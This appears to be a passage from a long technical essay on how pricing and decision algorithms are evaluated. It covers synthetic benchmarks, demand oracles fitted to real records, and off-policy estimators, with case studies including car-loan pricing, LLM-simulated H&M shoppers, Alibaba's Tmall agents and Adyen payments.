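Invented data also played a large part in the case for training forecasting models to improve decisions. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) proposed training a model to reduce the regret of the decisions it leads to, instead of its prediction error. Regret is hard to minimise directly, so the paper derived an easier substitute called SPO+. In experiments on shortest routes and investment portfolios, this approach could improve decisions significantly, particularly when the forecasting model was misspecified, meaning that no setting of it could match the truth, as when a straight line has to fit a curve.

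Ordinary training performs better when the model has the right form. *Addressing misspecification in contextual optimization* (2024) describes a comparison by Hu and colleagues in which SPO+ had lower regret than ordinary training with a misspecified model and higher regret with a well-specified one. The paper's own experiments used 20 training records per problem and 96 problems at each of four settings. Ordinary training did better the closer the model was to the truth, and the paper's new method outperformed it as the model moved further away.

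The researcher running such an experiment chooses how misspecified the model is, so they can make either method win. The result is still useful because it shows sellers that they need to find out how far their own model is from true demand. Investors can test a method more directly than a shop can, because market records show what any portfolio would have earned, provided its trades were too small to move prices. *Smart Predict–then–Optimize Paradigm for Portfolio Optimization in Real Markets* (2026) applies the approach to real portfolios.

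### The dispute over synthetic benchmarks

Researchers who estimate treatment effects have argued about this for years. They face the same problem as the shop, with price as the treatment.

In *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data*, Gentzel, Garant and Jensen (2019) surveyed 111 papers on causal methods. Of the 91 that reported an evaluation, 74 used synthetic data, and only six checked estimated effects against the results of real interventions. Gentzel and colleagues object that researchers tend to invent data that suit their own methods, and that they can include only the influences they already know about.

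One study tested whether methods rank the same on synthetic data as on real data. It used software because an experimenter can run the same task under every setting and record every counterfactual outcome. The researchers fitted a causal model to the real results, generated synthetic data from it and ranked three methods on both. Some rankings agreed, but those for the Postgres database differed clearly. The ranking on synthetic data also depended on which method was used to fit the model. This is direct evidence that rankings on synthetic data can differ from those on real data, though it comes from only three software systems.

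*Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (Curth, Svensson and colleagues, 2021) examined a popular benchmark that combines real facts about 747 infants with invented test scores. In an earlier study, a neural network had an average error of 0.88 on this benchmark, compared with 3.8 for a causal forest. In the benchmark's formula, scores follow an exponential curve without treatment and a straight line with it. Curth and colleagues changed the formula so that treatment added a linear term to the untreated score. The causal forest then did best throughout, and almost all the other rankings reversed.

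One response is to tailor the simulation to the dataset at hand. Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński (2018), in *Mostly Harmless Simulations?*, tested this on a job-training programme that had assigned places by lottery, so they knew it raised earnings by about $1,794. They replaced the lottery's control group with people from a national survey and applied seven estimators to 1,000 samples. They then tested whether either of two kinds of tailored simulation could identify the best estimator. One gives a pretend treatment to untreated people, and the other draws new data from distributions fitted to the original.

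Both simulations did worse than a random pick at finding the estimator with the smallest bias. The estimators they chose were, on average, about $490 and $600 more biased than the best one, compared with about $190 for a random pick. They did much better on mean squared error, which also counts random scatter. Their choices had errors 18 and 16 per cent above the minimum, against 142 per cent for a random pick, but resampling the original records (the bootstrap) did better still, at 8 per cent. In a version of the data where the recorded facts fully accounted for who got training, the simulations slightly beat the bootstrap on mean squared error but were still no better than chance on bias.

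Advani and colleagues explain that a tailored simulation can go wrong when outcomes vary more among treated people than among untreated ones, because a pretend treatment group drawn from untreated people lacks that extra variation. In an example with two estimators, the tailored simulations picked the better one 1.9 and 3.0 per cent of the time when the variation differed in this way, and 97.6 and 100 per cent of the time when it was equal.

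Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that synthetic experiments are necessary, though not sufficient. They argue that researchers can see every counterfactual outcome and change one condition at a time only with invented data. They ask researchers to state exactly how they generated their data, to test methods where their assumptions fail, and to add complications one by one. They are more wary of generators fitted to real data. RealCause, a widely used one, had reproduced an average effect of 4.02 with an error of 0.17. When they changed only the random seed, the error reached 1.77, and across different versions of the dataset it reached 9.45.

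They also tested a leading method on two invented worlds with identical records but different counterfactual outcomes, much like Alice's and Bob's models of the hoodie shop. The method's estimates always matched the same world, so they were badly wrong whenever the other was true. Theory predicts that the records cannot distinguish the two worlds, but the experiment showed which one the estimates would match.

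The critics' own evidence supports part of this defence. Curth and colleagues could show why the rankings reversed because they changed one formula and held everything else fixed, which is not possible with real data. They recommend combining simulations with real data, and Gentzel and colleagues do not want to abandon synthetic data either.

Randomised price trials, as well as synthetic data, can give reliable answers about pricing. Revenue depends on average demand, which a trial measures at the prices it includes, though it does not show what each customer would have done at another price. When a simulation study fully discloses its demand formula, readers can see which method the formula favours, but they still have to judge whether the formula resembles their market. Methods can also perform poorly on real-world data. *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?*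 (2025) ran 16 modern methods on 43,200 datasets and found that 62 per cent of the estimates were worse than assuming no effect.

Advani and colleagues suggest varying a simulation's settings to see which ones affect performance. One setting in the busy-day shop is the number of extra items the crowd buys for each £1 on the price. It was two in the original example. The table gives the results for other values, with true demand still 100 − 5*p* and the system fitting a line to the records each time.

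| Extra items per £1 | Price the system chooses | Revenue it forecasts | True revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £10.00 | £500 | £500 |
| 1 | £11.50 | £529 | £489 |
| 1.25 | £12.00 | £540 | £480 |
| 2 | £14.00 | £588 | £420 |

The current price of £8 earns £480. The system earns less than that once the crowd effect exceeds 1.25 items per pound, even though its forecast revenue keeps rising. To use that threshold, the shop would have to measure its own crowd effect, for instance by choosing between two prices at random each morning.

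## Tests against a demand model fitted to real records

Researchers usually make a simulated market more realistic than an invented one by fitting a demand model to a firm's own records and treating that model as the truth. *Localized exploration in contextual dynamic pricing achieves dimension-free regret* (2024) calls this a parametric bootstrap, or calibration. The paper fits a linear demand model to past sales, uses it to simulate customers for a new pricing method, and reports revenue gains above 5 per cent on most products.

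Testing a policy against a fitted model is very common. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) collected 55 papers published in *Management Science* over the past decade that reported a gain from a data-driven policy. All but two estimated the gain with a fitted model, and many of those gave no reason to trust the model.

### How the test works

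Suppose a shop has two years of daily records, each with a price, the day's sales and details such as the product and the season. Researchers first split the records so that the system under test and the oracle model learn from different rows and do not share the chance errors behind the optimiser's curse. The most careful split that Bastani and colleagues describe uses four samples, one each for training the system's forecast, optimising the policy, training the oracle and scoring.

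*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) is a benchmark for choosing who receives a fixed number of equally costly offers. When a policy was learned and scored on the same data, a partial split that used separate data only for the outcome model increased the over-optimism. Splitting the whole procedure ensured that no record used for scoring had helped to choose the policy. The resulting score describes the training procedure, not the exact policy a firm would get by retraining on all its data.

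Next, the researchers fit the oracle. If it has the same form as the system's forecast, such as an S-shaped curve in price, the test comes close to an inverse crime and cannot reveal that real demand follows a different curve. Choosing another form addresses this problem but doesn't make up for a missing column, such as the number of people entering the busy-day shop. An oracle with that column might have exposed the system's mistake.

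Some studies then train the system on the real sales in its share of the records and use the oracle only for scoring. Others keep the real prices and product details but replace the real sales with simulated sales drawn from the oracle, which gives the system an easier problem. The simulated sales depend only on the price and the recorded details, so no unrecorded factor confounds them, even if the real records were heavily confounded.

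In these tests the trained system chooses its own decisions, and some of them may fall outside the range the records cover. *Personalized Policy Learning through Discrete Experimentation* (2026) studies a video platform that randomly offered its less active creators 178, 358, 538 or 718 points for posting a video, or no reward. The rewards raised the share who posted by 13 to 20 per cent. Because the rewards were random, the records of 7.35 million users contain no confounding. But the study also lets its optimiser search rewards up to 1,000 points, and above 718 the predicted response comes entirely from the shape of the fitted curve.

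After that, the oracle scores the decisions. An oracle that returns only average demand can overstate the revenue of a shop with limited stock. In the jacket example, true demand at £60 averaged 80 and the shop had 100 jackets, which gave revenue of £4,800. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 50 or 110. The shop then sells 50 or 100 jackets, 75 on average, and takes £4,500. With the same amount of variation, revenue at £40 stays at £4,000 because the shop always sells out. The lift from raising the price is therefore £500, but an oracle without noise would give £800. Noise also matters when the oracle supplies the training data. Two noise-free sales figures at different prices determine a straight demand line exactly, and no real shop could learn its demand that quickly.

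Finally, the researchers compare the new decisions with past decisions and with the oracle's optimum. The oracle has to score the past decisions too, because its errors can cancel only if it scores both policies. If it overstates sales by 10 per cent at every price, comparing its revenue estimate for the new policy with the revenue in the log would show a 10 per cent gain even if both policies earned the same. The past policy must also be the one the seller actually used. *Localized exploration in contextual dynamic pricing achieves dimension-free regret* compares its method with a curve fitted to past prices, which it assumes the seller was using.

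### Interest rates on car loans

A study of consumer credit shows how much the choice of oracle can change a result. *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit* (Khraishi and Okhrati, 2022) used about 189,000 applications that an online car lender in the United States approved between 2002 and 2004. Each record contains the interest rate offered and whether the applicant took the loan.

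The study compared two pricing systems. The first uses Conservative Q-Learning, which estimates the long-run value of each possible rate from old records. It deliberately lowers its estimates for rates that seldom appear in those records, which keeps its choices close to past practice. The second is a standard profit optimiser that fits a logit curve to applicants' answers and picks the rate with the highest expected profit.

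The expected profit on an application is

*A* × [(1 − *D*) × (*T* − *C*) − *D* × 0.5 × *C*],

where *A* is the chance that the applicant accepts, *D* the chance of default, *T* the total repayments and *C* the cost of the capital. Khraishi and Okhrati estimate *D* from the applicant's credit score, so the oracle has to supply only *A*. Their main oracle is another logit curve. In it, each extra percentage point on the rate roughly halves the odds of acceptance, and does so for every applicant.

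Conservative Q-Learning and the profit optimiser were trained on applications up to May 2004 and tested on the 21,471 applications from June to August. Conservative Q-Learning raised expected profit by about 21 per cent and changed rates by less than 15 per cent on average. The profit optimiser raised expected profit by 34 per cent and changed rates by 24 per cent on average.

The main oracle is a curve fitted to the full dataset, including the test applications. Including them probably made little difference, since they are only 11 per cent of the records and the curve has just 15 coefficients. It matters more that the profit optimiser used the same type of curve, fitted to the other 89 per cent. The 34 per cent gain is therefore close to the optimiser's own forecast of the gain.

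Khraishi and Okhrati recognised that the choice of oracle affects the estimates, so they scored both systems again with other models, including gradient boosting and neural networks, which predicted acceptance about as well as the logit. The profit optimiser's result ranged from a loss of 7 per cent to a gain of 34 per cent, with an average gain of 12.6 per cent. The highest figure came from the logit, and the paper calls this strong evidence of overfitting. Conservative Q-Learning's gains ranged from 5 to 24 per cent and averaged 13 per cent. The profit optimiser was therefore well ahead under the main oracle, but the two systems were about level on average.

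The researchers also ran the second design, in which the training data come from an oracle. They took about 30,000 applications from California, replaced the real answers with answers drawn from each of five response models, and compared profit with the highest profit possible under that model. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the others.

| Model that generates the answers | Past rates, share of optimum | Conservative Q-Learning | Profit optimiser | Lift, Conservative Q-Learning | Lift, profit optimiser |
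|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 74.5% | 90.7% | 99.8% | 21.7% | 34.0% |
| Logit, with price response varying by applicant | 72.6% | 87.2% | 95.2% | 20.1% | 31.1% |
| Separate logit for each customer segment | 57.4% | 86.1% | 83.4% | 50.0% | 45.3% |
| Logit that changes over time | 88.1% | 92.1% | 91.2% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Neural network | 76.9% | 84.0% | 83.1% | 9.2% | 8.1% |

The profit optimiser wins when true demand follows one logit for everyone, and Conservative Q-Learning wins narrowly in the last three rows. The lift varies even more than the ranking, from about 4 to 50 per cent. Although the first row covers only one state, it nearly reproduces the headline gains of 21 and 34 per cent, as one would expect if the headline test amounts to assuming that a logit is true.

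The range of results across oracles reflects only uncertainty about the form of the model. Every oracle learned from the same lender's records, and Khraishi and Okhrati note that those records omit relevant facts, such as a recent job loss that might lead someone to accept a poor rate for fear of getting no other offer. They found no information on how the lender set its rates, so it is hard to judge how much confounding remains. The score also leaves out two effects that the paper stresses. Higher rates can attract riskier borrowers, but *D* does not change with the rate. Current rates also affect future business, which is the main argument for reinforcement learning, but the oracle does not model this.

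One finding does not depend on the oracle. Without using the test applicants' answers, Conservative Q-Learning cut rates by an average of 28 per cent for those who had refused the lender's offer and by about 5 per cent for those who had accepted. It had learned to tell the two groups apart, but this does not show how many of those who refused would have accepted the lower rate.

### Trousers and fifty imagined customers

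The more recent *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* (Huang and Wang, 2026) uses a language model to build the oracle. Its data are a year of online sales of 100 popular H&M trouser products, each sold at five or more prices. Huang and Wang sorted past customers by age, buying frequency, usual price and favourite type of product, and kept the 50 largest groups as "personas". They gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini a description of each persona, the product's text and photograph, and a list of prices, and asked for the chance of a purchase at each price. For one persona and a pair of skinny jeans, the estimated chance of a purchase fell from 95 per cent at $11.99 to 64 per cent at $19.99.

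No shop sells to 95 per cent of the people who look at a product, so Huang and Wang adjust the answers in two ways. They first estimate what share of visitors each persona represents, including an extra persona that never buys. Suppose 5 per cent of visitors belong to a persona with a 30 per cent chance of buying, 10 per cent belong to one with a 10 per cent chance, and the rest never buy. The overall chance is 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 2.5 per cent. If 200 people see the trousers that day, average sales are five pairs, and the number sold follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 200 tosses of a coin that lands heads 2.5 per cent of the time.

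The second adjustment corrects the probabilities themselves. For each answer *q*, the calibrated probability *q*′ satisfies

log(*q*′ / (1 − *q*′)) = *a* + *b* × log(*q* / (1 − *q*)),

where *a* moves every answer up or down and *b* stretches or compresses the differences between them. With *a* = −4 and *b* = 0.5, for example, 95 per cent becomes 7.4 per cent and 64 per cent becomes 2.4 per cent. Because *b* must be positive, a price with a higher answer keeps a higher probability. The sales records determine *a*, *b*, the persona shares and the number of visitors, but the order of the answers comes from the language model. This may be an advantage over an ordinary oracle, since the direction of the price response does not come from H&M's possibly confounded records.

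Huang and Wang fitted the model to 60 products and forecast daily sales of the other 40. They scored the forecasts by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole predicted distribution with the actual outcome. Lower is better, and when the forecast is a single number the score equals the absolute error. The calibrated model scored 0.94 and the uncalibrated one 1.00. A model that used embeddings (numerical summaries of the text and images) instead of the language model's answers scored 0.99, and a simple bell-curve model scored 1.19. The calibrated model did about 5 per cent better than the embedding model, averaged over ten random splits.

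Even the best of these models has large errors. If a model's predicted distributions were right, a tenth of actual sales figures would fall in the lowest tenth of those distributions, a fifth in the lowest two tenths, and so on. For the calibrated model, the largest departure from this pattern was about 30 percentage points. The records also omit days on which a product sold nothing. Huang and Wang allow for this when fitting, but they cannot check whether the model predicts zero-sale days at the right rate, which directly affects average revenue.

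The pricing test used the calibrated model as the true demand model, because it had forecast best. One copy, fitted to 60 products, generated sales for 25 others. A second copy, trained on a small part of those simulated sales, chose prices for the remaining 15 products, and the first copy scored them. With about 73 simulated sales records, fewer than three for each of the 25 products, the second copy earned over 90 per cent of the best possible revenue.

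This figure shows that a seller whose customers behaved like 50 weighted personas could learn good prices from very few records. It doesn't measure what H&M would earn, and Huang and Wang don't compare the chosen prices with the ones H&M charged. It also doesn't show what happens when customers behave differently, because both copies have the same form and use the same answers from the language model.

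The 90 per cent is also hard to judge without a baseline. The second copy could choose only prices that H&M had already charged for the product, so the records cover every choice, but large mistakes are also less likely. For the skinny jeans and the one persona above, multiplying each of the ten listed prices by the language model's raw answer gives a best price of $14.99. A price drawn at random from the list would earn 96 per cent as much on average, and the worst price 88 per cent. Calibration changes these figures and could make a random choice look much worse, but the test needs that comparison. Using the embedding model as the truth would be another useful check, since it forecast nearly as well.

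### Coupons in a simulated grocery shop

Some fitted demand models cover a customer's behaviour over many visits. *Simulation-Based Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Personalized Retail Promotions* (Xia, Narayanamoorthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulator called RetailSynth to test software agents that choose which coupon to send each shopper. Each simulated shopper decides whether to visit, which categories to buy from, which product to choose and how many to buy. A good visit makes the next one more likely, so a coupon can bring in revenue later.

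The researchers had earlier fitted the simulator to a public set of grocery records. For each kind of decision, the largest gap between the simulated and recorded distributions was under 20 percentage points. For the coupon test, however, they raised the chance of a visit from about 50 to about 90 per cent, to produce more purchases to learn from, and cut the catalogue from 26,176 products to 2,514, partly to reduce computation. The earlier fit is therefore weak evidence that the version used to score the agents matches real shoppers. The higher visit rate may also have affected the value of coupons, since a coupon cannot do much to bring back shoppers who already come about 90 per cent of the time.

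Xia and colleagues sent random coupons to 100,000 simulated shoppers for 50 periods. They trained five agents on the results, then ran the simulation for another 20 periods with the agents choosing the coupons. The table gives revenue relative to that from random coupons, which is set to 1.

| Policy | Revenue | Average discount |
|---|---|---|
| No coupons | 1.12 | none |
| Two linear agents | 1.26 each | 0.69 each |
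| Proximal Policy Optimization, a reinforcement-learning agent | 1.26 | 0.58 |
| Neural Boltzmann, a neural-network agent | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| Deep Q-Network, a reinforcement-learning agent | 0.96 | 1.71 |

Sending no coupons is the useful baseline because it was the best policy that treated everyone alike. The best agents earned 26 per cent more revenue than random coupons but only 12.5 per cent more than no coupons, with a standard error of 0.06 on each revenue figure. Four of the five agents beat random coupons, and three beat sending none.

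Some of these results depend on how the researchers built the simulator. Xia and colleagues suggest that the linear agents did well because the link between coupons and revenue in the simulator is simple, and that a random coupon policy gave the agents good data to learn from. A real retailer would probably have sent its past coupons to selected customers, which would confound the data. The researchers also tried 20 settings for each agent and kept the ones that earned the most in the same simulator, so the settings may suit its peculiarities. They then retrained and rescored the chosen agents, which reduces the effect of luck in the scores but doesn't remove this advantage.

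The paper recommends deploying Proximal Policy Optimization because it matched the highest revenue with smaller discounts, but acknowledges that moving from simulation to real shops would need a more accurate model of customers. One result may be useful even without that model. With a tenth of the training data, the linear agents lost only about 1 per cent of their revenue, while Proximal Policy Optimization lost about 7 per cent. A small retailer might therefore start with a simple agent, although the simulator's simple structure probably helped the linear agents here too.

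### Does the ranking survive a different oracle?

Researchers often defend these tests by saying that they only want to know which method is better. *Personalized Policy Learning through Discrete Experimentation* fits a neural network to all 7.35 million users of the video platform's experiment, then uses that network both to generate training data and to score the competing policies. It argues that the network need not match reality because every method faces the same one. This makes the comparison fair within the simulation, but the same method might not win elsewhere, and several studies have tested this by changing the oracle.

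Gerrits and Akkerman (2026), in *Why Customer Choice Models Matter*, tested the fees that online grocers charge for delivery slots. They found the best fees under each of seven models of how customers choose a slot, then scored each set of fees under the other six. Four of the models are close relatives of the logit, and using the wrong one of these cost at most 4 per cent of profit. Including a fifth model, in which some customers leave when their preferred slot is missing, raised the loss to as much as 22 per cent. When customers always picked their favourite option, with no randomness, fees from any of these five models earned only 45 to 48 per cent of the possible profit.

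A team that used only three versions of the logit as oracles would thus have found its policy robust, although a less similar oracle could have halved the profit. Gerrits and Akkerman call testing a policy on the model that produced it the "known-model fallacy" and admit to having committed it themselves. Their figures probably overstate how much the models would disagree for a real seller. They chose the models' settings instead of fitting all seven to one set of records, so the models can differ even in how many customers buy at all. Models fitted to the same records would at least roughly agree on sales at the prices in those records.

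The ranking of two systems can also reverse when the demand model changes. *Scalable Dynamic Pricing of Substitutable Products through Structure-Guided Policy Learning* (Su, Désir and Parmentier, 2026) compares two systems for pricing several flights on the same route. One learns the value of each remaining seat and converts it into a price with a formula that is correct for logit demand. The other learns prices directly. When simulated passengers all followed one logit model, the system with the formula earned more in nine of ten markets, by at most 2.2 per cent. When passengers were a mixture of four types, from holidaymakers to hurried business travellers, it earned 7 to 31 per cent less than the other system in all ten.

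Because these markets were simulated, Su and colleagues could measure how much revenue is lost by relying on a fitted demand model. For each market, they generated sales records, fitted a single logit to them, and used it to choose among six standard pricing rules. They then used the simulated passengers' actual choices to find each rule's true revenue. In 5 of 20 markets, another of the six rules would have earned between 4.5 and 34.7 per cent more than the chosen one. In the worst case, passengers did follow a logit, so the fitted model led to the wrong choice even though it had the right form.

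*Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026) compared methods for predicting whom an action, such as showing an advert, will influence. One comparison used the real responses in nearly 14 million records from the advertising company Criteo, and a version with the same people and adverts but simulated responses. The top method on each set of responses tied for second on the other. The rankings therefore agreed only partly, and they come from six methods and a single run. They also used different measures, because real records do not contain the counterfactual outcomes used to score methods on the simulated version.

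Gerrits and Akkerman advise scoring each policy under several plausible models and perhaps choosing the policy with the best worst case. In the credit study, this would favour Conservative Q-Learning, whose lowest estimate was a gain of 5 per cent, over the profit optimiser, whose lowest was a loss of 7 per cent. The rule protects the lender only against the possibilities covered by the models it tests.

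### Separate oracles with the same error

Bastani and colleagues examine four common reasons for trusting a fitted demand model: it predicts accurately on held-out records, the past decisions were made at random, the model is flexible enough to represent true demand, and it was trained on separate data from the system being tested. They prove that tests can still show large false gains when all four hold.

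The cause is regularisation, which pulls a flexible model's estimates towards a default value where data are scarce, so that the model doesn't fit noise. Suppose a shop usually charges £10 for a scarf and has charged £16 on only a few randomly chosen days. It sells 50 scarves a day at £10, for revenue of £500, and 25 a day at £16, for revenue of £400. A model that pulls its sales estimate for £16 halfway towards the usual 50 predicts 37.5 sales and revenue of £600. An oracle trained on the other half of the records has just as few days at £16, so it makes the same adjustment and also predicts about £600. The test then shows a 20 per cent increase in revenue from a price that would reduce revenue by 20 per cent. Held-out error stays low because almost all the held-out days have the usual price.

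Bastani and colleagues tested how much this kind of evaluation can overstate gains in refugee resettlement, where several countries have used algorithms to match refugees with cities where they are likely to find work. Published studies had estimated that matching would raise employment by 22 to 75 per cent. The researchers built a simulated population that closely resembled the one in an early study, but in which no matching could beat random placement. When they applied that study's algorithm and evaluation method to this population, the method still reported a gain of about 60 per cent. A version that repeatedly resampled the data also reported large, stable gains.

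This result shows only that the test would have reported a large gain whether or not the real matching algorithms worked, not that they fail. Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the researchers behind the published estimates before releasing it. One of the teams responded by re-estimating the gains from the recorded placements and outcomes alone, without a model to predict what would have happened elsewhere.

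## Estimates from recorded decisions, without a simulator

One of the refugee-matching teams used off-policy evaluation to re-estimate its gains without a prediction model. This method scores a new policy using outcomes observed under past decisions. It works best when those decisions were partly random, with known probabilities, as when a shop sets each customer's price by lottery.

Suppose a shop offered a product at £8 to 900 randomly chosen customers and at £10 to 100 others. The true purchase rates are 60 per cent at £8 and 50 per cent at £10, so expected revenue per customer is £4.80 at £8 and £5.00 at £10. The shop would earn more revenue by charging everyone £10, but it doesn't know these rates and has only its log to estimate them from.

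### Keeping the records that match

The simplest method throws away every record in which the old price differs from the new policy's price and averages the rest:

estimate = Σ *kᵢrᵢ* / Σ *kᵢ*

Here *rᵢ* is the revenue from customer *i*, and *kᵢ* is 1 if the recorded price is within a tolerance *ε* of the price the new policy would charge, and 0 if not. A wider tolerance keeps more records, but some of their prices are further from what the new policy would charge.

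To score "charge everyone £10", the shop averages the revenue from the 100 customers who saw that price. Each brought in either £10 or nothing, so the standard deviation is £5 and the standard error of the average is 5 / √100, or £0.50. The true gap between the two prices is £0.20, so £8 would wrongly come out ahead in about 35 per cent of logs this size. For an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result, the shop would need roughly 52,000 customers at the same nine-to-one split, or 16,000 split evenly. The shop has no records for a price of £14, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no estimate.

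Matching also gives wrong estimates when the old policy offered a price to some customers more often than others. Suppose the shop offered £10 to half of its 500 weekend visitors but only a tenth of its 500 weekday visitors, and that 70 per cent of weekend visitors buy at that price against 30 per cent on weekdays. Charging everyone £10 would bring in £5.00 per visitor. The matched records average £6.33, because five-sixths of them come from weekends.

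### Weighting the records

Inverse propensity weighting corrects this imbalance. It gives each record the weight

*wᵢ* = *new*(*pᵢ* | *xᵢ*) / *old*(*pᵢ* | *xᵢ*),

which is the probability that the new policy would charge the recorded price *pᵢ* in situation *xᵢ*, divided by the probability that the old policy would. The estimate is then

(1/*n*) Σ *wᵢrᵢ*,

where *n* counts all the records, including those with a weight of zero. Weekend visitors who saw £10 get a weight of 2, and weekday visitors a weight of 10. The total is 250 × £7 × 2 + 50 × £3 × 10 = £5,000, or £5.00 for each of the 1,000 visitors, which is correct.

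Large weights make the estimate erratic. In the first shop, a computer might give each of the 1,000 customers a one-in-ten chance of seeing £10. If 110 happen to see it and 55 of them buy, the purchase rate exactly matches the true rate, but the estimate is 10 × 55 × £10 / 1,000, or £5.50. Self-normalised weighting divides by the sum of the weights (here 1,100) instead of by *n*, which gives £5.00. This method can be slightly biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as records accumulate.

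How much the weights matter also depends on how many people buy. A customer who refuses brings in nothing, whatever the weight, so plain weighting is steadier when purchases are rare. *Loss Functions for Discrete Contextual Pricing with Observational Data* proves this for pricing and derives another estimator for markets where most people buy. Weighting the refusals instead of the sales gives a simple example of how that could help. If 99 of the 110 customers had bought, the plain estimate would be £9.90. Subtracting the weighted refusals, 10 × 11 × £10 / 1,000 = £1.10, from the full £10 price gives £8.90, much closer to the £9.00 that those customers spent on average.

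Weighting needs overlap, meaning that the old policy had some chance of charging every price the new policy might charge. It would not have helped the busy-day shop, because the shop's log did not record the size of the crowd.

### Putting a demand model back in

The direct method fits a demand model to the log and averages its predictions for the new policy's prices:

(1/*n*) Σ *r̂*(*xᵢ*, *new*(*xᵢ*)),

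where *new*(*xᵢ*) is the price the new policy would charge and *r̂* is the model's forecast of revenue. This is an oracle model under another name. It uses every record and gives an answer at any price, including £14. A straight line through the two true purchase rates predicts that 30 per cent will buy at £14, for £4.20 a head. A curve with constant elasticity, which passes through the same two points, predicts 38 per cent and £5.32. The first curve makes £14 the worst of the three prices, and the second makes it the best.

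The doubly robust estimator starts with the model's forecast and corrects it with the weighted errors that the model made on the recorded prices:

(1/*n*) Σ [*r̂*(*xᵢ*, *new*(*xᵢ*)) + *wᵢ*(*rᵢ* − *r̂*(*xᵢ*, *pᵢ*))].

Suppose the model wrongly forecasts £5.60 a head at £10. The 110 customers who saw that price spent £5.00 on average, so the forecast was £0.60 too high. The correction is 110 × 10 × −£0.60 / 1,000 = −£0.66, which gives an estimate of £4.94. This is better than the model's £5.60 or plain weighting's £5.50. With overlap, the estimator is right on average if either the model or the probabilities are correct, which is why it is called doubly robust. At £14 every weight is zero, so there is no correction and the estimate is just the model's forecast.

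### Matching at Alibaba

Alibaba used the matching rule to choose between pricing agents before deploying them on Tmall, its Chinese online marketplace. *Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that set each product's price once a day, using its past prices and sales, its visitor numbers and the state of similar products. An agent could choose only prices between the product's recent low and high. Liu and colleagues ruled out an A/B test because, they write, showing customers different prices at the same time is illegal.

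The offline test used 60 days of sales of more than 40,000 everyday consumer goods, about 2.4 million records. The agents were trained on the first 59 days and scored on the last, by averaging the rewards from products whose actual price was close to the agent's choice. Rewarding an agent for the change in revenue per visitor worked better than rewarding it for revenue per visitor itself, which was only weakly related to price for these goods. An agent that could choose any exact price (DDPG) also beat one that chose from 100 price bands (DQN), once both had been trained on enough records.

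This test is weak evidence. Liu and colleagues did not weight the records, and they scored each agent on a different set of products, those where it happened to agree with the people or rules that set the price. An agent could score well by agreeing with them on products that were selling well anyway. The test also covered only one day.

The field tests, which began in July 2018, lasted much longer. Instead of running an A/B test, Liu and colleagues compared the products priced by the agents with products of the same brand and category that sold in a similar way and were still priced by managers. To check this method, they had tracked two such groups for 30 days under the same pricing policy. The year-on-year change in revenue per visitor was almost identical in the two groups, at 1.00 and 0.99 on a common scale.

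In the first field test, a DQN agent priced 500 luxury products in a clearance sale, and managers priced a comparison group of 2,000. The agent's products were mostly handbags and clothes, with about ten of each in stock. The two groups had equal revenue per visitor in the 15 days before the sale. During the 15 days of the sale, revenue per visitor averaged 0.22 for the agent and 0.16 for the managers, on a scale where the managers' first day is 1. The managers cut prices below cost and averaged a small loss per visitor, while the agent made a profit on most days.

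The second test compared 1,000 everyday products priced by the agent with 3,000 priced by managers. Over 30 days, the year-on-year change in revenue per visitor was 5.10 times as large for the agent's products as for the managers'. This ratio compares changes in revenue, so if the managers' products had gone from £1.00 to £1.01 per visitor, the agent's would have gone from £1.00 to about £1.05. Liu and colleagues do not give the underlying amounts. They then split the agent's products at random between DQN and DDPG for another 30 days. DDPG scored 6.07 and DQN 5.03, against 1.00 for the managers.

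The offline test had therefore ranked the two agents correctly. This is only one comparison, however, and the offline test did not include the managers' prices, so it gave no forecast of the gain that the field tests could check. The field results are also weakened because managers and agents priced similar products that may compete for the same shoppers.

### Logs in which prices barely move

Matching was possible at Alibaba because prices there varied. Many firms charge everyone in the same situation the same price. Elmachtoub, Gupta and Zhao (2023) note in *Balanced Off-Policy Evaluation for Personalized Pricing* that even a 2 per cent rise across the board then leaves no overlap between the old and new policies. Their estimator keeps the doubly robust formula but computes its weights without the old policy's probabilities.

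The analyst first specifies a set of plausible revenue functions. Revenue per customer must lie between zero and the price, and its difference from a reference model must be smooth, within a limit called Γ. For any set of weights, a solver then finds the plausible function that would make the estimate most wrong. The procedure chooses the weights that make this worst case as mild as possible. One version minimises the worst-case squared error, and another maximises the revenue that the firm can count on with high probability.

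In a simplified version of the idea, suppose 10,000 customers all saw a price of £10 and spent an average of £5.00 each, with a standard error of £0.05. If revenue per customer cannot change by more than £0.50 for each £1 change in price, then at £10.20 it is between £4.90 and £5.10, give or take the sampling error. The shop still can't tell whether the price rise would increase revenue, but it knows that any loss would be small. At £14 the range is £3.00 to £7.00, which is too wide to be useful.

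Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that, with enough overlap, the squared error of their method shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, as it does for doubly robust methods. They also report better results than existing estimators on a real pricing dataset. The difficulty is choosing Γ, the limit on how quickly revenue changes with price. They suggest ways of estimating it, but a log with a single price can't show how revenue changes with price, so in that case Γ has to come from a judgement about customers.

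### Estimates set beside real A/B tests

The payments company Adyen has compared off-policy estimates with a year of its own A/B tests. Its system decides how to submit each card payment, for instance by changing some of the accompanying data, so that the customer's bank is more likely to approve it. Egg (2025), in *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen*, reports that 58 per cent of the company's A/B tests were flat or inconclusive, and that these took up more than 20 weeks of testing time a year.

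Adyen's system normally picks the option with the best forecast, so those decisions provide no selection probabilities for weighting. But it sends some traffic to randomly chosen options, and Egg used the payments from that traffic. For each completed A/B test, he calculated the live result and four off-policy estimates of it.

| Estimator | Weekly correlation with live results |
|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | above 0.8 |
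| Self-normalised weighting | above 0.8 |
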